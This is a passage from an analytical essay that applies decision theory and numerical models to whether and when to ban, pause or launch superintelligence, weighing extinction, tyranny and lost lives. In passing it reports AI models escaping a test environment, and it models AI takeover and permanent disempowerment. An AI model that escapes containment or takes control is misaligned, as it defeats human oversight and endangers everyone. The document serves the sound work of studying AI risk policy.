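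Precaution helps to choose between two dangers if one is much less familiar. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) discusses an argument by Simon Grant and John Quiggin about choosing between an option whose consequences people understand well and one whose consequences depend heavily on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of the known risks alone will underestimate the danger of the unfamiliar option. This argument favours a ban, because people have long experience of inspectors, police and dictators, but none of minds that greatly outperform their own. It favours a long and intrusive ban much less, because nobody has lived under a worldwide regime that uses AI to search for forbidden AI.

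Kaivanto prefers to compare the harm from wrongly blocking a technology with the harm from wrongly allowing it. In his model, regulators should block the technology if wrongly allowing it would do far more harm, allow it if wrongly blocking it would do far more harm, and otherwise wait and monitor. This middle range disappears for people who don't trust the science at all, because they would learn nothing from more monitoring. They then demand either a ban or no restrictions, depending on which mistake they fear more. The current argument over superintelligence seems much like this.

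Kaivanto suggests running small, time-limited trials, which regulators call sandboxes, during the waiting period. These are sensible for most AI, but a trial stays small only if the system can't escape from it.

### Planning for the worst case

Maximin is a stricter rule that ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives an example in which one option gets you either $100 or a bullet, and the other gets you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely the bullet is, taking the $50 option seems wise.

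The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *‘We simply do not know’*, asks when regulators should follow this rule. He starts from the philosopher John Rawls's three conditions: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the risky option. Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible.

Superintelligence arguably meets most of these conditions, because its probabilities are unreliable and its worst outcomes are unacceptable. Some people doubt that the threat is credible, including James Fearon, who questions how anyone can define something they cannot yet conceive of. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall and co-authors, replies that a threat is not improbable just because it is hard to conceive of. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine,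 but biological warfare turned out to be a real danger.

The condition about gains is harder to meet. Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst outcomes from AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Someone dying of a disease that superintelligence might cure cares a great deal about those gains.

Even if superintelligence met all the conditions, maximin would not settle whether to ban it, because a secret project might build it despite the ban. The worst case is therefore the same with or without a ban, and maximin gives a tie. Anyone who uses maximin to support a ban has to assume that the ban will work, which is a judgement about probability.

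Sunstein also objects that following maximin can mean sacrificing a lot to avoid a little. Suppose one option has a best outcome of 15 and a worst of −6, while another has a best of 10 and a worst of −5. Maximin requires choosing the second, even if nobody much minds the difference between −5 and −6. He thinks the rule makes most sense when one worst case is far worse than the other, the possible gains are similar and avoiding the danger doesn't require too great a sacrifice. He still considers strong protective measures reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability, including one caused by AI, if it would be imprudent to wait and learn more.

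### Minimising regret

Minimax regret breaks the tie. Regret is the difference between the loss you suffer and the smallest loss you could have had if you had known the truth. The rule picks the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. In this example, extinction is a loss of 100 and tyranny a loss of 60:

| What turns out to be true | Loss without the regime | Loss with the regime | Regret at rejecting the regime | Regret at adopting it |
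|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is deadly and the regime would stop it | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Superintelligence is safe and the regime would become a tyranny | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Superintelligence is deadly and the regime would fail to stop it | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The worst loss is 100 whether the regime is adopted or rejected, so maximin ranks the two options equally. The worst regret is 100 for rejecting the regime and 60 for adopting it, so minimax regret favours adopting it. The case in which everyone dies either way doesn't affect this result, which seems right because the choice makes no difference there. If tyranny were a loss of more than 100, minimax regret would favour rejecting the regime.

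But under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody chooses can reverse the decision between the existing ones. Suppose somebody proposes an all-out race that would bring a gain of 50 if superintelligence is safe and a loss of 150 if it is deadly. Hardly anyone wants the race, and its own worst regret is 150. But its gain in the second row raises the regret of adopting the regime there from 60 to 110. Rejecting the regime without racing still has a worst regret of 100, so the rule now selects that option.

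Like maximin, minimax regret ignores probability, so a one-in-a-million tyranny counts as much as a likely one. This is a serious defect if there is any evidence about which row of the table is true.

### When only a range is available

People who reject exact probabilities often have a point. Sunstein quotes the political theorist Jon Elster, who said you could get a political scientist to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but asked who would consider acting on it. The same objection applies to estimates that a regime will last for a thousand years. Sunstein doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years.

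The economist Charles Manski thinks researchers should report the range of estimates that credible assumptions support rather than a single figure. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) calls the usual practice of making exact predictions from weak assumptions and limited data "incredible certitude". Much public argument about p(doom) takes a form of this he calls "dueling certitudes", in which contradictory predictions rest on different assumptions.

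Knowing only a range can still be enough to make a decision. Sunstein imagines a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. Regulators should adopt it even if they have no idea where in that range the benefits will fall.

The same method works for a preventive regime. Suppose, again for illustration, that it would cut the risk of extinction by between 1 and 8 points and add between 0.5 and 3 points of tyranny:

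| How bad tyranny is, compared with extinction | Is the regime worth having? |
|---|---|
| Less than a third as bad | Yes, anywhere in the ranges |
| Between a third as bad and 16 times as bad | It depends on the true figures |
| More than 16 times as bad | No, anywhere in the ranges |

Most people's views fall in the middle row, so these ranges are too wide to settle the matter for them. But the ranges show which research would help. If better evidence showed that the regime would cut extinction risk by at least 4 points, it would be worth having for anyone who thinks tyranny is less than 1.33 times as bad as extinction (4 ÷ 3).

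### Risk aversion

Measured by expected loss, a 1% chance of losing 100 is as bad as a certain loss of 1. Many people would rather take the certain loss. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) thinks this preference is rational and has an alarming consequence.

He uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that gives extra weight to the worse outcomes. For an option with two possible results, its value is

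worst result + R(p) × (best result − worst result)

where p is the probability of the best result and R turns it into a weight. If R(p) is just p, this is ordinary expected value. For a cautious person R(p) is smaller, for instance p^1.5. Pettigrew imagines a birdwatcher who can see 49 new species for certain, or take a 50% chance of seeing 100 and otherwise see none. The gamble has an expected value of 50 species, but to someone with this level of caution it is worth only about 35.

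Pettigrew then applies the theory to humanity's future. He supposes a one in a million chance of a long and wonderful future, a one in a billion chance of a long and equally miserable one, and a one in a thousand chance of extinction within a century, with a middling future otherwise. A donation to secure a happy future raises the chance of the wonderful one by three in ten billion. But it also raises the chance of the miserable one by one in ten billion, because people who try to secure a long, happy future may secure a long, miserable one instead.

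This donation is good by expected value, because it raises the chance of happiness three times as much as the chance of misery, but it is bad if we weight probabilities by R(p) = p^1.5. That curve is almost flat near zero, so a small increase in the chance of the wonderful future hardly counts. An increase in the chance of the worst result counts slightly more than it does in expected value. On Pettigrew's numbers, the donation adds more than 300 times as much weight to misery as to happiness. Under this weighting, a cautious donor should instead give to a charity that works for a painless end to humanity.

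He suggests that even people who are not cautious themselves should reach this conclusion. If a climber leads a roped party and some of the others would rather turn back than risk serious injury, she should probably turn back, even if most would go on. On this view, anyone making a decision that could harm others should give extra weight to the most cautious of them. In a later version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, he remains agnostic about the result, which many readers will take as proof that something is wrong with the ethics behind it.

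In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) doubt that the climbing example supports this. They argue that a duty not to expose people to serious risks without their consent would explain the intuition more naturally, though they don't claim that such a duty exists. Future people's attitudes can also depend on what we choose now, so there may be no fixed set of attitudes to consult.

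Their more practical reply is that anyone who fears a long miserable future should work to prevent it directly, for example by reducing the danger of permanent totalitarianism. If both would reduce misery equally, a better future is preferable to extinction, no matter how cautious you are. Trying to hasten extinction could also backfire. People won't all agree to stop having children, so extinction would probably take something like a great war or engineered diseases, which might leave survivors in the kind of world Pettigrew fears.

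Pettigrew's result also depends on the wonderful future being very improbable. In the example where the regime cuts the risk of extinction by 4 points and raises the risk of tyranny by 2, the same level of caution moves the break-even point only from 2 to about 1.96. This caution counts slightly against the regime, because the regime makes the worse of the two outcomes more likely. But attitudes to risk could explain much of the disagreement about a ban only if the people disagreeing were much more cautious than Pettigrew's birdwatcher.

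### Tiny chances of enormous harms

If severity has no limit, a tiny probability of a severe enough outcome can determine the whole decision. In Pettigrew's example, one donation buys malaria nets and adds an expected 630 years of human life, while another lowers the risk of extinction by only one in a million billion. If humanity could otherwise last a billion years with 10 billion people alive at a time, the second donation adds about 9,000 expected years and so ranks higher. Many people think a method that gives this answer must be faulty.

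The same thing can happen in a comparison between superintelligence and a ban. If the extreme outcome in the example were 10,000 times as bad as extinction instead of 100 times, the regime's extra 0.02 points would count as much as 200 points of extinction risk, far outweighing the 4 points in the example. If superintelligence added the 0.02 points instead, the comparison would favor the regime just as easily. Nobody can estimate s-risks nearly that precisely.

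This objection applies to arguments that rest on the most extreme outcomes, whether for or against a ban. It doesn't apply to the ordinary case against superintelligence, because a 10% chance of extinction isn't tiny. Scher and colleagues point out that societies take strict precautions, as in the nuclear industry, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

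One remedy is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. But 10,000 experiments, each with a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, would together carry a risk of about 1%, so the threshold has to apply to a whole policy, not to each act. Another remedy is to cap how bad an outcome can be. In the example, the cap would have to be below 200 times the badness of extinction to stop the 0.02 points from outweighing the whole 4-point benefit. Someone who accepts such a cap must accept that, beyond it, ten times as much suffering is no worse.

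The enormous numbers are also open to question. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* argues that preventing extinction soon need not make an astronomically valuable future much more likely. Survival may mostly lead to futures only slightly better than early extinction. If so, the benefit of a small reduction in risk is far smaller than in Pettigrew's charity example.

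*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites work by the economist Martin Weitzman and others as showing that ordinary expected-utility calculations break down under deep uncertainty about catastrophe, and that aggressive precaution is then justified. Suppose, for example, that for every possible disaster there is another ten times as bad and half as likely. Each then adds five times as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total grows without limit. This is a reason for precaution if only one path has such disasters. If both do, the calculation compares two infinite losses and gives no answer.

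A more workable approach is to leave out the extreme outcome at first, then ask how much its probability would have to differ between the two paths to change the decision. For someone who thinks tyranny is exactly as bad as extinction, the regime in the example is worth having unless it raises the probability of the outcome 100 times as bad by more than 0.02 points. Evidence that the regime makes such an outcome more likely would be a good reason to redesign or reject the regime. If there is no evidence about which path makes the outcome more likely, its severity alone is not a reason to prefer either path.

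## What do numerical models of the choice conclude?

A ban on superintelligence would have a downside even if it never led to tyranny or war. About 170,000 people die every day (roughly 62 million a year) from disease, ageing and other causes, and superintelligence might eventually prevent most of these deaths. In the paper that lists the ways a pause could backfire, Bostrom weighs these deaths against the risk of extinction. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette, the common comparison.

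His models are based on a person-affecting view and count only people alive today. They also leave out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as digital minds that might suffer.

### Launch now or never

The simplest model has only two options, which are to launch superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

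(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 shows that the chance of survival, 1 − x, must be above 2.9%, so the risk of universal death must be below about 97%.

The general formula is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and m₁ is the risk after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold falls to 33%, or 67% if life also becomes twice as good.

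The 97% threshold also depends on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. If people discount the future by 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth about 18. The threshold then drops to 44%.

### How long to wait

People could also wait for researchers to make superintelligence safer. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk of a disastrous launch starts at p₀ and falls by a fraction g every year, while people go on dying of other causes. If the launch happens after t years, life expectancy is

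(1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀(1 − g)^t) ÷ m₁

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens as soon as the remaining risk is no more than

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r), where r = −ln(1 − g)

If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, it is best to launch once the risk is down to 18.6%. Another year of research would then remove about 2 percentage points of risk, but 2.5% of people would die during that year, and they would have had an 81% chance of surviving the launch. Waiting would therefore do about as much harm as good. If the risk starts at 50%, it takes 9.4 years to fall to 18.6%. If it starts at 5%, it is best to launch immediately.

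The table shows how the best delay changes as Bostrom adds further assumptions, each on top of the one before:

| Starting risk and yearly safety progress | Life-years only | 3% discounting | Life after launch twice as good | Diminishing value of life-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% risk, 10% progress | None | None | None | None |
| 20% risk, 10% progress | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
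| 50% risk, 1% progress | None | 29 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 50% risk, 10% progress | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% risk, 50% progress | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 80% risk, 1% progress | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years | 32 years |

Discounting lengthens the delay because it shrinks the value of the centuries that a successful launch would add. A better life after the launch is a reason to launch sooner. The last column is for people who would value ten extra years more if they otherwise had 30 years to live than if they had 1,390. They are more cautious about risking the years they already have.

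Even the best launch date can be very dangerous. With a 50% starting risk and 10% progress, the best launch date under the model in the last column is after 8.4 years, when there is still a 21% chance that everyone will die. With 1% progress, the risk at launch is 48%.

The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay, because it assumes everyone has the same 2.5% annual risk of dying. In a population of eight billion, that would be 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. Real deaths are concentrated among the old, so only about 0.8% of people die each year. At that rate, with 10% progress, the launch should wait until its risk falls to about 6%. This threshold would rise as today's population aged, but the 9.4-year delay should still be several years longer.

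### Hurrying first and pausing later

Bostrom also models his argument for pausing late, after somebody has built a superintelligence but before anyone deploys it. In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once it exists, the risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that. The two fast periods together cut the risk almost in half.

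If the risk starts at 50% in this scenario, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, just long enough to cover both fast periods. If developers could also shorten the first five years, the best strategy, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to skip them and then pause for 1.3 years.

Bostrom assumes the burst of safety progress and has no data from which to estimate its size. The strategy also requires developers to keep the system contained while they study it, and OpenAI has already had models escape from a test environment. Developers must also be able to stop, but Bostrom notes that the leading company is at most a few months ahead, so a rival could overtake it during a 1.3-year pause unless the rival agreed to pause too.

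He also models safety tests, assuming that a system's probability of failing a test equals its risk of catastrophe, so a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. In a scenario where superintelligence is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another scenario, good test results lead to earlier launches and slightly more risk. Testing is useful in both cases, but only if whoever decides when to launch acts on the results.

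### Who pays for delay?

A delay harms some people far more than others. Suppose that safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year and that people care only about their own life expectancy. The timing formula then implies that someone with five years left to live should want a launch once the risk is below 65%, but someone with 60 years left should want to wait until it is 13%. If the risk starts at 50%, the first person should want to launch today and the second in about 13 years.

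Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off is a reason to launch sooner, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and more to gain. Some people think a life of about 70 years is already complete, so extra years add little. That view would favour a longer delay, but Bostrom suspects people hold it mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness.

A delay would do less harm if people could live longer without superintelligence. A ban might allow specialised medical AI, for example. If such AI raised the average person's remaining life from 40 to 100 years, the now-or-never threshold would fall only from 97% to 93%. But in the timing model with 10% progress, the best time to launch would be when the risk had fallen to 8%, rather than 18.6%. Bostrom also calculates that the best pause would be longer if death rates fell dramatically while a finished superintelligence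 awaited deployment. Readers on LessWrong complained that he doesn't estimate how likely such a medical breakthrough is.

### Models based on wealth

In 2024 the economist Charles Jones published *The A.I. Dilemma*, an earlier model of the same choice. In it, a planner decides how many years to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. Bostrom notes that the answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer.

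A numerical example shows why. According to *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, American government agencies value the life of an average American at $10 million or more. Spread over 40 years, $10 million is $250,000 a year, about six times the yearly consumption of someone who spends $42,000. Suppose a year of life is worth 6 points now and a 1% rise in consumption adds 0.01 points. If the AI makes people 10% richer every year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, running it for another year is worthwhile if the extra wealth is worth more than 1% of the value of life.

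| How extra wealth counts | How long to run the AI | How much richer people become | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling of wealth adds the same value, without limit | 40 years | 55 times | 33% |
| Each doubling adds half as much as the last, and life can never be worth more than 7 points a year | 4.5 years | 1.6 times | 4% |

In both rows, an extra dollar has the same value today. The rows differ only in how much a rich person gains from becoming richer. If AI also lowers death rates, people should accept much more risk, because another year of life is still valuable to someone who has all the money they want.

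Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model AI that does every economically valuable job better than people. They expect economic growth to rise towards 20–30% a year, but only if people hand over all important decisions to the AI, since slow human decisions would otherwise hold back the economy. They treat this handover as irreversible. Their formula for the probability of doom, which includes permanent disempowerment, is

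p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that somebody builds such AI, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ that an AI with good goals later goes wrong and can't be corrected. If all four are 50%, the total is 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%.

Growiec and Prettner find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction. If the planner can't eliminate the risk, they would often prefer not to build the AI. This second result reverses only if the value of extra consumption has no upper limit, and even then the planner would pay a lot for safety.

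The value governments already put on lives also supports heavy spending. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* cites an earlier model in which society would give up 28% of a year's GDP to avoid a pandemic that killed 0.44% of people. Spending on this scale makes sense only if it reduces the risk.

### Why the results differ

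| | Bostrom | Jones | Growiec and Prettner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main benefit of AI | Longer lives, and better ones in some versions | Economic growth, with lower death rates in one version | Economic growth |
| Value of extra benefits | Constant or slowly falling | Varied to test its effect | Limited in the main version |
| Worst outcome | Everyone dies | Everyone dies | Everyone dies or humanity is permanently disempowered |
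| Typical result | Launch now or within a few years | Depends on how fast wealth loses its value | Spend heavily on safety and often don't build |

If the choice is now or never and a successful launch would make the future k times as good as it would be without superintelligence, the highest acceptable risk of losing everything is 1 − 1/k. In Bostrom's simplest model, k is 35 (1,400 ÷ 40), so the threshold is 97%. With 3% discounting, k is about 1.8 and the threshold is 44%. If the only benefit is wealth and its value is capped as in the example above, k can't exceed 7/6, so the threshold is at most 14% however rich people become. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would soon cure ageing should therefore accept far less risk than Bostrom's models suggest.

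Counting future generations changes the timing even more. Suppose the aim is to maximise humanity's chance of survival, other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and safety research cuts the risk from superintelligence by 10% a year. People should then wait until that risk falls to about 0.9%, because the only risk in waiting is that something else wipes out humanity first. If the risk from superintelligence starts at 50%, the wait is about 38 years, compared with 9.4 years if only the life expectancy of people alive today counts.

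Caring about the distant future can favour faster progress over delay. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that speeding up all technology equally can reduce the total risk of catastrophe, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage and richer societies pay more for safety. For example, if a dangerous stage carries a 0.2% yearly risk, shortening it from 50 years to 25 cuts the total risk from 9.5% to 4.9%. This argument is good for risks that build up over time, but much weaker for superintelligence if most of the danger comes from the launch itself, since arriving sooner leaves less time to make the launch safe.

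### Objections to Bostrom's models

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's paper an argument for rushing ahead. He objects that it leaves out future generations, to which Bostrom gave enormous weight in his earlier work. He also thinks that most people wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand years of life. He offers no survey to support this guess, but many people do care about things that life expectancy doesn't measure, such as whether humanity continues.

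Bostrom's surgery analogy also leaves out consent. A patient can refuse an operation, but people can't opt out of a superintelligence that somebody else launches. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. Bostrom replied to a similar objection on LessWrong that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a decision no matter who makes it. That is true, but it leaves open who has the right to take the risk.

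On future generations, Bostrom said he does not think the person-affecting view is correct, all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complicated ethical view and thinks its implications are worth working out. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people. His critic Oliver Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out.

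Even modest concern for the future changes the results considerably. One reader supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, they could then wait nearly 20 years before launch instead of 9.4. Average life expectancy would fall from about 910 years to 820, but the risk of extinction at launch would fall from 18.6% to about 6%.

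Another reader attacked the 97% figure by proposing a different deal: kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. This gives the same average life expectancy as a 97% chance that everyone dies, and almost everyone would find it horrifying. It would even be better than the gamble for anyone who cares about future generations, since the survivors could have children.

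Bostrom answered that the figure is the risk below which launching raises life expectancy, and that calling it an acceptable risk would be misleading. He added that killing people deliberately may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that the reader's deal would treat people very unequally. The first reply defends the arithmetic well, and he does write in the paper that the models alone don't support any particular policy. But he also writes in the abstract that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". Häggström fears that politicians and AI companies will remember that message and forget the qualifications.

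### Adding fates worse than death

None of these models puts a separate value on vast suffering or permanent tyranny. The worst outcome in Bostrom's model is death, which counts as zero years of life. Growiec and Prettner include permanent disempowerment but leave out deliberate misuse by people, and therefore most cases of authoritarian capture.

The simplest model is easy to extend. Suppose a launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 1% chance of leading to a fate worse than death. That leaves an 89% chance of 1,400 good years. If the terrible fate is as bad for each person as losing Y years of good life, launching beats never launching when

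0.89 × 1,400 − 0.01 × Y > 40

Launching is therefore the better choice unless Y is more than 120,600 years. To reach that threshold, each year of suffering would have to be 86 times as bad as a good year is good if the suffering lasted 1,400 years, but only about 1.2 times as bad if an AI kept its victims alive for 100,000 years.

The threshold is much lower if people can delay the launch. If safety research cuts both risks by 10% a year, some delay is better than an immediate launch once Y is above about 10,700 years. A 1% chance of a terrible fate can therefore be a good reason to postpone superintelligence even when it doesn't justify a permanent ban.

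Counting digital minds could overturn the result. Eight billion people with 120,600 good years each would have about 10^15 good years in total. If one star supported 10^25 suffering minds, and each mind's year of suffering cancelled out one person's good year, their suffering would outweigh that total in about three thousandths of a second.

Tyranny barely affects the model, because long lives dominate the calculation. Suppose a dictator used superintelligence to keep everyone alive for 1,400 years, and each year under the regime was worth only a tenth of a year today. That would count as 140 years, more than three times the 40 that people can expect now. If a ban had a 3% chance of producing a tyranny that made people's remaining 40 years worthless, those years would be worth 38.8 on average, and the highest acceptable risk from a launch would rise only from 97.1% to 97.2%.
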